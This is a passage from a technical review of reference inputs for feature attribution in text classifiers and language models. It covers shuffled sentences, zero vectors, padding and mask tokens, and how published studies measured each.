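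Over all 16 parts, both correlated poorly with the correct scores, at 0.05 for zero vectors and 0.12 for shuffled positions. The results varied so much between runs (by 0.36 and 0.27) that this difference means little. Lu and Datta, whose own method reached 0.96, suspect that the average over shuffles converges slowly and that the path of integrated gradients passes through position vectors that don't correspond to any valid sequence. The same shuffling worked well in a method without such a path, so the experiment is only weak evidence against shuffling itself.

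In the other experiment, the references were scrambled but contained different words. Fernando, Singh and Anand (2019), in *A study on the Interpretability of Neural Retrieval Models using DeepSHAP*, explained why three search models rated a document as relevant to a query. They kept the query fixed and tried five kinds of reference document:

- tokens that stand for unknown words
- randomly sampled words that are common throughout the collection
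- randomly sampled words that are unlikely given the query
- a random document from the collection
- a document from the bottom of the top 1,000 search results

The sets of top-scoring words from different references usually overlapped by less than half. As a check, Fernando and colleagues counted how many of the ten words ranked most important by the explanation method LIME were among the 50 highest-scoring words for each reference. The reference made of words that were unlikely given the query did best for two of the three models, with 89% and 64%, and for those models both kinds of sampled words beat both kinds of real document. For the third model, all five references scored between 76% and 80%.

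These results suggest that scrambled text doesn't necessarily spoil the scores if its words differ from those of the text being explained. But LIME isn't ground truth, and grammar probably had little effect on these models. One of them receives only a count of how well the document's words match the query, so it can't detect word order. A shuffled copy of the document would have given it the same input as the original, leaving no difference in output to attribute.

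Lists of reference inputs for text mostly omit shuffled text. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists the zero vector, the average embedding, and the unknown-word and mask tokens. The Alan Turing Institute's *Feature Attribution with Integrated Gradients in NLP* lists all-zeros, padding tokens and neutral text. Neither explains the omission, so the omission is only weak evidence that practitioners have considered and rejected shuffled text.

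Some sources mention random orders without shuffling the sentence. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022), for example, calculates Shapley values by starting with a reference made entirely of padding and adding the real words in random order, each in its own position.

General advice on choosing a reference is more clearly against shuffled sentences. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), which covers a widely used attribution library, recommends a reference that fits the context of the original text and stays within the natural data distribution. A shuffled sentence fits the topic but is not natural text. Sundararajan and colleagues want a reference with no signal and an output near zero, and a shuffled rave review may meet neither requirement. Lu and Datta expect most models and most people to classify "film the good very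 is" as positive despite its scrambled order.

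## Text: how language models respond to scrambled sentences

When a shuffled sentence is the reference, the model's output on that sentence, f(r), is the zero point of every score. Readers can calculate this output by hand for the small models above, but finding it for a trained model requires running the model on shuffled text. Many researchers have done this since 2020, mostly to test whether language models use grammar, and their results also show what a shuffled reference would measure.

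### Film reviews and grammar

Researchers train BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT on large amounts of text, then train them further for a single task. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested all three models on GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. For each task, they chose examples that the model classified correctly, half from each class. They then shuffled the words of one sentence in each example and ran the model again. They also tested swapping just two nouns. The table shows the share of predictions that stayed correct, where guessing would give 50%.

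| Task | What the model judges | All words shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable | 50.7% | 71.8% |
| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 75.7% | 85.9% |
| QQP | Whether two questions are duplicates | 83.2% | 86.9% |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 83.9% | 96.5% |
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is favourable | 84.0% | 97.8% |
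| QNLI | Whether a passage answers a question | 89.4% | 94.3% |

On the grammar task, the models classified most shuffled sentences as unacceptable. Shuffling therefore changed about 50% of predictions, mostly for sentences that were originally acceptable. So a shuffled reference suits a grammar checker only when the model classifies the original sentence as acceptable. Otherwise, the model usually classifies both versions as unacceptable, which leaves little difference in output to attribute to the words. A corrected version of the sentence would be a better reference for finding the mistake.

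Language models can still classify film reviews after the words are shuffled because a single word often indicates whether a review is favourable. Pham and colleagues took reviews that RoBERTa still classified correctly after each of five shuffles, and used LIME to find the most important word in each. The review was always favourable if a dictionary listed that word as positive, and unfavourable 94.4% of the time if it listed the word as negative. They estimate that a single word is enough to classify at least 60% of the reviews.

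For questions and passages, RoBERTa uses a different shortcut. It has 144 attention heads, components that relate words in a text to one another, and 15 of them match similar words in the question and the passage wherever they appear. Switching off these 15 heads lowered accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0%.

*Out of Order* allows any new word order, so some neighbouring words can stay together. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* used a stricter shuffle, which leaves no original pair of neighbouring words intact, and found similar results. After this shuffle, RoBERTa kept its prediction for 84.8% of film reviews and 88.4% of question pairs. In the same study, a model trained only on shuffled reviews classified 92.0% of intact reviews correctly, compared with 94.0% for one trained on intact reviews. Word order evidently adds little information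 about the sentiment of these reviews.

The type of network matters as well as the task. Taware, Varat and colleagues (2021), in *ShufText*, shuffled film reviews and also questions that a model had to sort into six classes, such as places, people and numbers. They counted how many of each model's correct predictions survived:

| Model | Film reviews | Type of question |
|---|---|---|
| CNN (convolutional network) | 93.3% | 85.8% |
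| LSTM (reads words one after another) | 92.2% | 94.2% |
| ULMFiT (pretrained LSTM) | 83.4% | 71.2% |
| BERT | 83.0% | 66.5% |

BERT was the most accurate model on intact text and the most sensitive to shuffling. It may have relied on the opening words of a question, which often reveal the type of answer, but Taware and colleagues did not test this. Because the classes are close to topics, BERT's sensitivity to shuffling shows that a topic classifier does not always ignore word order.

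Scrambled text also retains some information about its author. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier was up to 88.9% accurate at identifying which language model had written a text whose words had been shuffled. Shuffling the letters reduced accuracy to between 49% and 56%.

### When the prediction survives

If the model gives nearly the same output for a text and its shuffled copies, f(x) − f(r) is close to zero and the scores mostly cancel, as they did for the model that adds up word weights. The survival rates above suggest this would happen for most film reviews.

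Shuffling a sentence can change a model's confidence even when the predicted label stays the same. In *Out of Order*, average confidence on film reviews fell from 0.99 to 0.96 after shuffling. With the shuffled review as the reference, attribution on the probability scale would have only 0.03 to divide among the words. The corresponding logits are about 4.6 and 3.2, a difference of 1.4. A reference with a logit of 0 would give a total of 4.6, so the shuffled reference would still leave out about 70% of that total. These figures are only a guide, because the confidence on any one review may differ from the average.

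When most shuffles of a text barely change the model's prediction, the few that do can dominate the averaged scores. Suppose a model gives a favourable review a 0.99 probability of being positive, four of its shuffled copies 0.96 each, and a fifth copy 0.05. The average reference output is 0.778, so the averaged scores add up to 0.212. The fifth copy accounts for 0.94/5 = 0.188 of this total, or almost 90%. A user would think the scores describe the review, but they mainly reflect one word order that happened to change the prediction.

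This problem shows up in the outputs on the individual shuffles but not in their average. For about 65% of the film reviews, RoBERTa correctly labelled all five shuffled copies that Pham and colleagues tried, so a shuffled reference leaves little difference in output to explain. For the rest, a user should check which shuffles account for the total.

### When the prediction changes

When scrambling a sentence changes the model's prediction, an attribution method can divide that change among the words, but the cause of the change may be unclear. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled sentence pairs from MNLI, where a model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They shuffled both sentences in each pair 100 times, leaving no word in its original place. For the pairs that RoBERTa-large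 had originally classified correctly, it still gave the correct label on an average of 70.7% of the shuffles. It labeled at least one shuffle correctly for 98.7% of all pairs, but was right on only 90.6% of the intact pairs, so some shuffles turned a wrong answer into a right one.

Before running these tests, they described three ways in which a model might respond:

- It treats scrambled sentences as meaningless and always answers "neutral".
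- It can't decide and gives each of the three labels the same probability.
- It ignores word order and answers as it did before.

Suppose each model assigns the intact pair a probability of 0.99 for "follows". With a shuffled reference, the scores add up to about 0.99 for the first model, 0.66 for the second and 0 for the third. All three models could agree on every ordinary pair of sentences, so these totals differ only because the models respond differently to shuffled ones. Sinha and colleagues found that real networks came closest to the third model, but none matched it exactly.

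When shuffling a text's words changes a real network's output, the shuffling may have removed information, or the network may be reacting to broken grammar. *Rissanen Data Analysis* (2021) avoids this ambiguity by examining the datasets instead of a network's output. It measures the length of the shortest code for the correct labels, given the texts. For MNLI, the code was 75% of its baseline length with shuffled words and 50% with words in order. For CoLA, shuffled words did not shorten the code at all. Word order therefore carries information about the labels in both datasets. These results don't show how much of a particular network's output change comes from losing that information, and f(x) − f(r) gives only the combined effect.

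Several experiments show that networks equally good at ordinary text can react very differently to unfamiliar text. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to give uncertain predictions on shuffled sentence pairs. The share of pairs with at least one correctly labelled shuffle fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on intact pairs went from 90.5% to 90.8%. Taware and colleagues gave BERT an extra class for shuffled text. It then recognised 98.0% of shuffled film reviews and still classified 91.9% of intact ones correctly, compared with 92.5% before. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) reports that adding a class for invalid text made models highly sensitive to shuffling.

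BERT would give an intact review almost the same output before and after this training, but the review's attribution against a shuffled reference could change completely. The all-zeros reference for DNA had the same problem, since two models agreed on every real sequence but disagreed at the reference. With text, the disagreement may come from whether the developers included scrambled sentences in the training data, which has little to do with the user's question.

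### When the model recovers the original

A large language model may also work out what the scrambled text originally said. The clearest evidence comes from *Unnatural Error Correction*, in which Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled the letters within each word but kept the words in order, so that "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters" became "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs". They used sentences from recent news so that the models were unlikely to have memorised them.

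When restoring scrambled sentences, GPT-4 reduced the number of single-character edits separating them from the originals by more than 95%. In a second test, it answered multiple-choice questions using scrambled sentences as evidence. It was more accurate with intact evidence than when random letters replaced the words, and fully scrambled evidence preserved 87.8% of that gain. Falcon-180b and Llama-2-70b did much worse than GPT-4 on fully scrambled text.

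Shuffling letters to destroy the meaningful units, as in DNA, may not work in text. If a model reads "odog" as "good", the shuffling has not removed the word. *Word Form Matters* (Cao et al., 2025) reports that language models recover such words mainly from their letters, using specialised attention heads, and rely less on the surrounding text. Moving letters between words would probably do more damage, but the paper did not test this.

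If the model fully recovers the original, f(r) equals f(x) and the scores add up to zero, which hides even the effect of word order. For "not good film", a model that recovered "not good" from every shuffle would give a total of 0 instead of the earlier −10/3. A user might then conclude that the model ignores word order, although it needs the order to process the original correctly.

The model may also recover the wrong sentence. "The man bit the dog" contains the same words as "the dog bit the man", which describes a much more common event. If a model reads the shuffled words as the more common sentence, the attribution compares a man biting a dog with a dog biting a man. That comparison might be useful, but the user did not choose it. The risk is smaller when only one order makes sense. In "the girl ate the apple", the words alone show who ate what, so their order is redundant. *When does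 word order matter and when doesn't it?* (2024) proposes that many models cope with shuffling because of this redundancy, and finds that they have trouble with some sentences whose scrambled words give little information about the original.

The evidence that models restore word order is weaker than the evidence that they restore letter order. Sinha and colleagues found that transformers more often kept the correct label when a shuffle placed words next to their usual kinds of neighbours, such as nouns next to adjectives. They speculate that the models partly reconstruct the sentence. Preserved word pairs alone can't explain the result, since models still correctly labelled about 66% of the shuffles that kept the fewest pairs.

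Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, asked models to restore the order directly. A scrambled sentence often has several valid orders, so they used 3,543 four-character fixed expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with one correct order. They tested twelve models on all 23 wrong orders of each expression. When models had to answer at once, the best recovered 31% of them, GPT-4o 23% and DeepSeek-V3.2 20%. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 62% when the prompt asked it to reason first.

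The models often explained an expression's meaning correctly even when they failed to write it in the right order. So a low recovery rate does not make shuffled text a neutral reference, because the model can still respond to its meaning.

Swapping two nouns can help a user distinguish a model that ignores word order from one that recovers the original order. The new sentence is usually still grammatical, so there is no scrambled order to repair, and a model that uses word order should change its answer if the meaning has changed. In one of Pham and colleagues' examples, a passage says how long Phillips managed the Apollo programme. RoBERTa gave a 99% confidence score that this passage answered the question "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?", which is better explained by the model ignoring word order than by it recovering the original order.

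### Shuffled reasoning in current models

Few recent experiments shuffle single sentences, but Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, shuffled the long chains of reasoning that current models write before answering. They tested three models on competition mathematics and programming problems. Each model received the intact problem and its own reasoning with all the words in random order, and had to answer immediately. The table compares each model's accuracy with shuffled reasoning, intact reasoning and no reasoning.

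| Model | Maths: intact | Maths: shuffled | Maths: none | Code: intact | Code: shuffled | Code: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78% | 78% | 0% | 56% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 62% | 4% | 50% | 31% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89% | 90% | 0% | 63% | 27% | 0% |

In mathematics, two of the models lost no accuracy when the words of the reasoning were shuffled. The answers are whole numbers that usually appear in the reasoning, and shuffling keeps those numbers. Replacing the digits with a filler symbol reduced accuracy to zero in the same study. If the shuffled reasoning were the reference input, the digits' attribution scores would largely cancel, even though the model cannot answer correctly without them.

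Programming is different because a solution depends on the order of its steps. OLMo did worse with shuffled reasoning than with none, so shuffled text isn't the same as missing text. If shuffling pushes the output below its level with no reasoning, scores measured against shuffled text would overstate what the intact reasoning contributed. On a third test, of graduate-level science questions, all three models fell between these extremes. DeepSeek, for example, scored 79% with intact reasoning, 70% with shuffled reasoning and 47% with none.

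It also matters whether the software shuffles words or tokens. Shuffling tokens instead of words lowered accuracy in mathematics to 1% for OLMo, 16% for DeepSeek and 3% for GPT-OSS. A user who follows the same procedure with tokens could therefore get nearly the opposite result.

Chen and colleagues also found a problem that affects attribution for any model that can reason. When they removed the reasoning but let the models write freely before answering, DeepSeek still solved 46% of the mathematics problems, compared with none when it had to answer immediately. With free writing, f(r) depends on both the reference text and what the model works out for itself. A user should therefore explain a fixed quantity, such as the logit of a particular answer directly after the text.

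A model's answer to a question can also stay the same when much else in the model changes. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares how pairs of models represent the same sentences internally, using a score that is higher when both models represent the same sentences as similar. The score was 0.47 for intact sentences, 0.44 when one model received paraphrases, and 0.22 when it received scrambled words. In the first layer, scrambled sentences scored almost as high as intact ones, and the gap grew towards the middle of the network.

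How often labels survive shuffling is therefore a poor guide for explaining the value of a unit deep inside a network. It may also be a poor guide for word prediction, the task language models are first trained on. Pham and colleagues cite an experiment by Ettinger in which shuffling the context reduced BERT's accuracy at filling in missing words by a factor of 1.3 to 2.

Most of this evidence is about English. Sinha and colleagues found similar results for Chinese, where 72.6% of shuffles of correctly classified pairs kept their label. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) notes that studies across several languages remain rare. Shuffling should remove less information in languages where word endings mark who did what, so the results for English may not apply to them.

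### Is insensitivity to word order a fault worth exposing?

One argument for shuffled references is that a model's output should depend on word order. On this view, scores that add up to zero against a shuffled sentence reveal a fault in the model, and a reference that hid this fault would be worse.

For some tasks, insensitivity to word order is clearly a fault. Pham and colleagues found that models often judged a question and its shuffled copy to be duplicates. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, people classifying sentence pairs got 77% right with intact text but only 35%, close to chance, with scrambled or otherwise damaged text. Sinha and colleagues gave two experts 200 shuffled pairs, all of which RoBERTa had labelled correctly, and the experts scored 58% and 38%. The models were evidently using cues that readers do not use or do not consider sufficient.

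Word order appears to matter less for film reviews. Pham and colleagues trained RoBERTa further to tell real sentences from ones with two words swapped, which made it more sensitive to word order. Its average accuracy rose slightly on four other tasks, but on film reviews it fell from 94.5% to 94.2%. A reviewer who writes "thrilling" usually liked the film, so a model can reasonably use that word wherever it appears.

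Even where insensitivity to word order is a fault, one can find it without attribution. Running the model on the text and on some shuffled copies gives the same information as the total of the attribution scores. Repeating this for many texts gives a survival rate, which all of these studies report and which can be compared between models and with people. The scores of single words add nothing to the diagnosis and can mislead, as does the −1 for "the" in "the film was very good".

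To see how shuffling affects individual words, one can explain the original and shuffled texts against the same third reference. Pham and colleagues did something similar with LIME, which estimates a word's importance by masking random sets of words. For each task, they took 100 examples that the model still classified correctly after each of five shuffles, and compared the words' importance before and after shuffling. Importance fell by an average of 0.036 for grammatical acceptability and 0.019 for RTE, but changed by only about 0.008 for the other four tasks. The comparison shows that a word like "thrilling" matters to the model regardless of its position. If the shuffled review had been the reference, most of that word's contribution would have cancelled.

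## Text: zero vectors, padding and mask tokens

A reference for measuring what the words in a text contribute must remove those words. The usual method keeps the text's length and replaces every token's embedding with the same vector, the filler. Software normally leaves the start and end markers unchanged. The common fillers are a vector of zeros and the embeddings of the padding, unknown-word and mask tokens.

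In the model that adds up word weights, the ideal filler adds nothing to the output. If a filler adds u at each position, a word with weight w scores w − u. In "the film was very good", with weights 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4, a filler with u = 0.5 gives each neutral word −0.5, "very" 0.5 and "good" 3.5. The scores add up to 2.5 instead of 5, and the shortfall grows with the length of the text. Unlike the mean weight that shuffling subtracts, u is the same in every text, so "good" scores 3.5 in every review. For each of the four fillers, there is a different argument that u is close to 0.

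### Zero vectors

Sundararajan and colleagues report that a vector of zeros works well for text. They suggest this is because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so in the limit a word with no importance would have an embedding of zero. They used this reference for their question classifier and a translation system. In the translation system, the scores linked German words to their English counterparts, such as "morgen" to "morning".

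Their reasoning works if each position contributes v·e + b to the output, where e is the token's embedding, v is a list of weights and b is a constant. Shrinking e then shrinks v·e, and a zero vector leaves only b. But as with the shifted digit images, we could add the same vector to every embedding and adjust b so that the output for every real text stayed the same. The output for the zero vector would still change, so whether zero is neutral depends on where the embeddings happen to lie.

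In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) suspect that a zero vector is an unsuitable reference for word embeddings. They applied integrated gradients to a model that answers questions about a passage and saw no clear pattern in the scores for the examples they looked at. They speculate that the zero reference was the main reason, and they call the choice of a better one an open problem.

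Their own method uses a small network to decide which tokens to keep and replaces the others with a learned vector. Training adjusts the network and the vector together to remove as many tokens as possible while keeping the explained model's output close to the original. This avoids assuming that a zero vector carries no information. However, the learned vector is tuned to one model and one dataset, and to preserving the output when it replaces dispensable words, so it may poorly represent the absence of an important word.

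### Padding tokens

Software adds padding tokens to short texts so that it can process them together with longer ones, and it normally excludes these tokens from the model's computation. A padding reference puts them in positions that the computation includes.

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) argues that the padding embedding is untrained, so it could lie close to some words and far from others by accident. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) suggests that training may change it. Both can be right, because models differ in how they handle padding. Padding is a questionable reference input in either case, since training its embedding doesn't teach the model to read it as a missing word.

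Suppose the padding vector is so close to the vector for "dull" that its weight is also about −3. The reference is then effectively "dull dull dull dull dull", so "the" scores about 0 − (−3) = 3, and the map would show a neutral word as strong praise.

### Mask tokens

BERT and similar models learn language by predicting words hidden by a mask token. The token can stand for any word, so Enguehard expects its embedding, ideally, to be equally close to every word. Enguehard acknowledges that a trained token seems an odd choice for a reference meant to be uninformative.

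BERT's pretraining only partly justifies using an all-mask text as a reference. It hides about 15% of the tokens at a time, so the model is almost never trained on a text made up entirely of masks. Masks are also usually absent when developers train the model further for a task such as rating reviews. The model therefore learns how to handle a mask within a sentence, but not what rating a fully masked review should get.

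*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates this with a BERT model that rates single words from a sentiment dictionary. The reference for every word is a single mask token, which never appears in the dictionary, so the model's output for it depends largely on chance factors such as the random initial weights. For example, two training runs might both rate "decent" at 0.6, while one rates the mask at 0.3 and the other at 0.8. The attribution for "decent" would then be 0.3 in the first model and −0.2 in the second.

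### An empty question

A filler can also replace only part of the input. Mudrakarta and colleagues (*Did the Model Understand the Question?*, 2018) used an empty question as the reference for question-answering models. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* cites their work as an example of a zero-vector reference.

If the reference keeps the same picture or passage, the scores measure only what the wording of the question adds. Suppose a model is given a photograph of a red ball, and it assigns the answer "red" a probability of 0.9 for "what colour is the ball?" and 0.4 for an empty question. The scores of the question's words then add up to 0.5. This reference would fail the near-zero rule, but the 0.4 is worth reporting because it shows that the model gave "red" substantial probability even without a question.

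### The output for a text made of filler

Sinha Roy and Kundu tested the near-zero rule by running a model on texts that contained only mask tokens or only padding tokens. Some of the outputs exceed 1, so they are not probabilities.

| Text made of | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding tokens | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

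At 25 tokens or more, the mask satisfies the rule but padding does not. However, an output near zero doesn't prove that the model treats the masks as missing words. If the output for a 100-token review is 3, the scores add up to 2.93 with the mask and 1.88 with padding. For a single token, the outputs for the two fillers are about equally far from zero, and even at ten tokens the output for the mask is 0.48. A filler that suits full reviews may therefore be a poor choice for search queries or headlines.

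Neither filler adds a fixed amount to the output per token, since the output would then grow in proportion to the length. A word can therefore score differently in a short text and a long one simply because the output at the reference, f(r), has changed. Anyone comparing scores across texts should record f(r) for each length.

### Paths through real words

Integrated gradients needs more than a sensible endpoint. Between a word and the filler it evaluates the model at vectors that belong to no token. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replace the straight line with a path that stays near real words. They use padding as the reference, and build the path backwards from the word:

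1. Find the word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary.
2. Choose one of them. One version of the method takes the neighbour that needs the least change in the next step.
3. Adjust the chosen embedding so that each of its numbers lies between those of the word and the filler. This is a point on the path.
4. Go back to the first step with the chosen neighbour, until there are enough points.

The method then multiplies the gradient at each point by the distance to the next one and sums the products. Sanyal and Ren tested it on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa with three sets of film reviews, and report that it beat integrated gradients and other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

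The neighbours can take the path away from the filler, so Sinha Roy and Kundu first space points evenly along the straight line and then look for a real word near each one. This brings the sum of the scores closer to the required total. For BERT on IMDB, a collection of long film reviews, they found that the scores from Sanyal and Ren's path missed that total by a median of 110%, compared with 15% for their own.

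### One word at a time

Enguehard sees a different problem with the straight line. Integrated gradients moves all the words towards the filler together, so at the midpoint every word's embedding is halfway between its original value and the filler's, and the sentence's meaning may have little to do with the original. Sequential integrated gradients moves one word at a time and holds the others fixed.

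Let rⁱ be the original text with a mask in place of word i only. Word i's embedding consists of the numbers xᵢⱼ, and the mask's embedding of the numbers mⱼ. The score of word i is

Cᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ − mⱼ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(rⁱ + α(x − rⁱ)) / ∂xᵢⱼ] dα

The sum runs over all the numbers in the embedding. The method repeats this for every word and finally rescales the scores.

Since only one word moves, summation-to-delta holds for each word separately. Enguehard states this property, which means that before rescaling

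Cᵢ = f(x) − f(rⁱ)

A word's score is the drop in output when a mask replaces that word. Two runs of the model give this score exactly, without gradients, and a text of N words needs N + 1 runs in total. Enguehard's procedure takes about N times as long as integrated gradients with the same number of points. It took around five days to process 2,000 IMDB reviews with BERT on one graphics processor. Computing the integral would be worth that time only to someone who wanted scores for the individual numbers in an embedding.

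Replacing one word at a time also brings back the saturation problem that references were meant to solve. If one favourable word is enough to produce the maximum output, masking either "brilliant" or "wonderful" alone in "a brilliant, wonderful film" doesn't change the output, so both words score 0.

The word scores also don't add up to the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for a fully masked one. Enguehard reports a gap of 4.82 for BERT on the short reviews of SST-2, compared with 0.30 for integrated gradients.

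### Does the test favour the mask?

These studies judge scores by what happens to the prediction when the top-scoring 20% of words disappear. Sanyal and Ren use three measures, and Enguehard follows their setup:

- Log-odds replaces the top words with a filler and records the change in the logarithm of the predicted class's probability.
- Comprehensiveness deletes the top words and records how far the probability falls.
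- Sufficiency keeps only the top words and records how much of the probability is lost.

Enguehard ran the methods with padding tokens and with mask tokens as the reference. The table averages comprehensiveness over the three models and three sets of reviews, and higher values are better. Gradient × input serves as a check because it uses neither token.

| Method | Padding reference | Mask reference |
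|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Discretized integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Changing the reference doubled the result for integrated gradients. It also reversed a ranking, since the path through real words does better than the straight line when the reference is padding but worse when it is the mask token. Much of the advantage that Sanyal and Ren found may therefore have come from compensating for a poor reference. Enguehard similarly concludes that staying close to real words matters less than Sanyal and Ren thought.

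The same problem affects Sinha Roy and Kundu's comparison. They use the mask for their own method, but their comprehensiveness figure for integrated gradients on DistilBERT and SST-2, 0.248, matches the one Sanyal and Ren obtained with padding. Sinha Roy and Kundu's method reaches 0.389, and they attribute the improvement to their new path. In Enguehard's tests on the same model and dataset, the ordinary straight-line path reached 0.445 with the mask as the reference.

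The log-odds measure is less trustworthy here. Sanyal and Ren replace removed words with zero padding, so their test represents missing words the same way a padding reference does, just as the erased pixels matched the black references in the digit experiment. Enguehard's results suggest that the test's filler changed along with the reference. For BERT on the Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, gradient × input has the same comprehensiveness (0.143) and sufficiency (0.438) in the padding and mask results, so its attribution scores can't have changed, but its log-odds is −0.806 in the padding results and −0.438 in the mask results.

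Comprehensiveness doesn't have this fault, because its results for gradient × input hardly change. The doubling for integrated gradients is therefore reasonable evidence that the mask works better than padding on these models. It is weaker evidence for sequential integrated gradients, which scores a word by the drop in output when the word disappears. The test measures the drop when several words disappear, so the method is likely to do well partly because the two measurements are similar. Deleting words can also leave broken sentences, which may cause some of the fall in probability.

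### Planted shortcuts

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* avoids removing words altogether. The researchers planted evidence in the training data, so that they knew which tokens a good attribution should rank highest. They invented tokens that appear in no real text and inserted them into copies of existing examples, with a label that followed one of three rules:

- One token determines the label by itself.
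- A token determines the label only if a certain other token is also present.
- Two tokens are present, and their order determines the label.

They did this for SST-2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, and trained BERT and an LSTM on the enlarged data. These models correctly classified at least 99.7% of new examples with planted tokens. Models trained on the original data classified 50% correctly, which shows that only the planted tokens revealed the label.

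Precision is the share of planted tokens that a method ranks at the top, counting the top token for the first rule and the top two for the others. The paper lists eight settings of integrated gradients, from two references, two output scales, and either 100 or 1,000 points on the line. It also reports results for padding. The table shows precision averaged over the three rules and three datasets.

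| Reference | BERT, logit | BERT, probability | LSTM, logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask (unknown-word token for the LSTM) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Zero vector | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Padding | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.82 |

For BERT, the choice of reference mattered a great deal, and the mask token did best on average. Its advantage over the zero vector almost disappeared when the researchers explained probabilities instead of logits. For the LSTM, all three references worked about equally well. Using 1,000 points instead of 100 rarely made a difference.

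The scores behind these averages vary widely. In short SST-2 reviews, padding found BERT's single planted token with a precision of 0.79, compared with 0.71 for the mask. When the order of two tokens determined the label, padding's precision fell to 0.14, while the mask's was still 0.71. All the results come from one trained copy of each model, so some of these numbers might differ with another copy.

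With the zero vector as the reference, integrated gradients on BERT had the same precision as gradient × input in all nine tests. Computing gradients at additional points between the zero vector and the input did not help find the planted tokens.

The best method for BERT used no reference and ranked tokens by the length of the gradient vector, with an average precision of 0.98. This works for finding a shortcut, but the lengths are never negative, so they don't show whether a word raised or lowered the output. They also don't add up to any difference in output.

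The study also contains some evidence for using the unknown-word token. LIME did better on BERT when it replaced words with unknown-word tokens (0.83, with 3,000 altered copies per text) than with masks (0.78). The researchers suspect this is because unknown words still appear while the model learns the task, but masks no longer do. Many newer models break unfamiliar words into known pieces, so their inputs rarely or never include an unknown-word token.

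### Training the model on incomplete text

Hase and colleagues object to fillers because people take an attribution to show what a model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar input the output also depends on the random starting weights and on settings that the developers chose. They find a more common objection unconvincing for a single trained model, namely that nobody can tell whether the output fell because information was missing or because the input was strange. In their view, replacing the words changed the prediction, and there are no separate causes to tell apart.

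They compared five ways of removing a token:

- deleting it
- replacing its embedding with zeros
- replacing it with a special token such as the mask
- averaging the predictions over plausible words in its place
- setting the model's attention so that it ignores the token

They measured how sensitive the models were to each of five kinds of removal, as a sign of how far each kind took the text from the training data. The models were more sensitive to some kinds than others, but training them on incomplete text helped much more than choosing the best kind of removal.

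In this training, every batch also contains a copy of each text that keeps the original label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Across six datasets, accuracy on ordinary text fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points.

The remedy suits Shapley values better than integrated gradients. The incomplete copies are just like the hybrids that Shapley values use, but integrated gradients also uses vectors partway between a word and the filler, which the copies don't contain. None of the copies is completely empty, so they don't include the reference itself.

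Developers could also add empty texts to the training data, each with the label of the original text. The model's best prediction for an empty text would then be how common each label is. In a balanced set of reviews, its output would approach a probability of 50%, or a logit of 0. In the Wikipedia comments, where 9% are toxic, it would approach a logit of about −2.3. The output at the reference would then have a clear meaning, and the scores would explain why the model rates a comment differently from an average one.

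All of this requires retraining, so it can't explain a model that is already in use. The retrained model may behave differently from the old one, even if its accuracy is nearly the same.

### Models that predict the next token

GPT-2 and most later chatbots learn by predicting the next token. They usually have no mask token, because they aren't trained to fill in hidden tokens in the middle of a text. Enguehard recommends padding for such models, while Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest padding or a zero vector. Both fillers did worse than the mask token on BERT, and neither paper's experiments include a next-token model.

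A padding token isn't always available. GPT-2 comes without one, so software often uses its end-of-text marker instead. During training, that marker separates unrelated documents, so a reference filled with it represents a long series of document endings. People who can only send text to a model have even fewer options, because they can't insert a vector of zeros.

Another solution is to build a model with a mask that is suitable as a reference. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model from Guide Labs. Models of this type learn to restore texts in which each token has been masked with probability t, which varies between 0 and 1. If training draws t uniformly from this range, a text of 20 tokens is completely masked in one out of 21 cases. With BERT's fixed masking rate of about 15%, this would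 almost never happen.

Madsen and colleagues say that this training gives the model a learned representation of "no information at this position", so removing tokens keeps the input within the training distribution. They use the mask as the reference when they trace an output back to the input tokens. Their reasoning is sound for texts with some or all tokens masked, and it answers Hase and colleagues' objection about the lone mask, but it doesn't extend to the fractional vectors that integrated gradients would need. The output for a fully masked text should also reflect how common each token is, so the scores would explain why the model chose a token more readily than its general frequency suggests.

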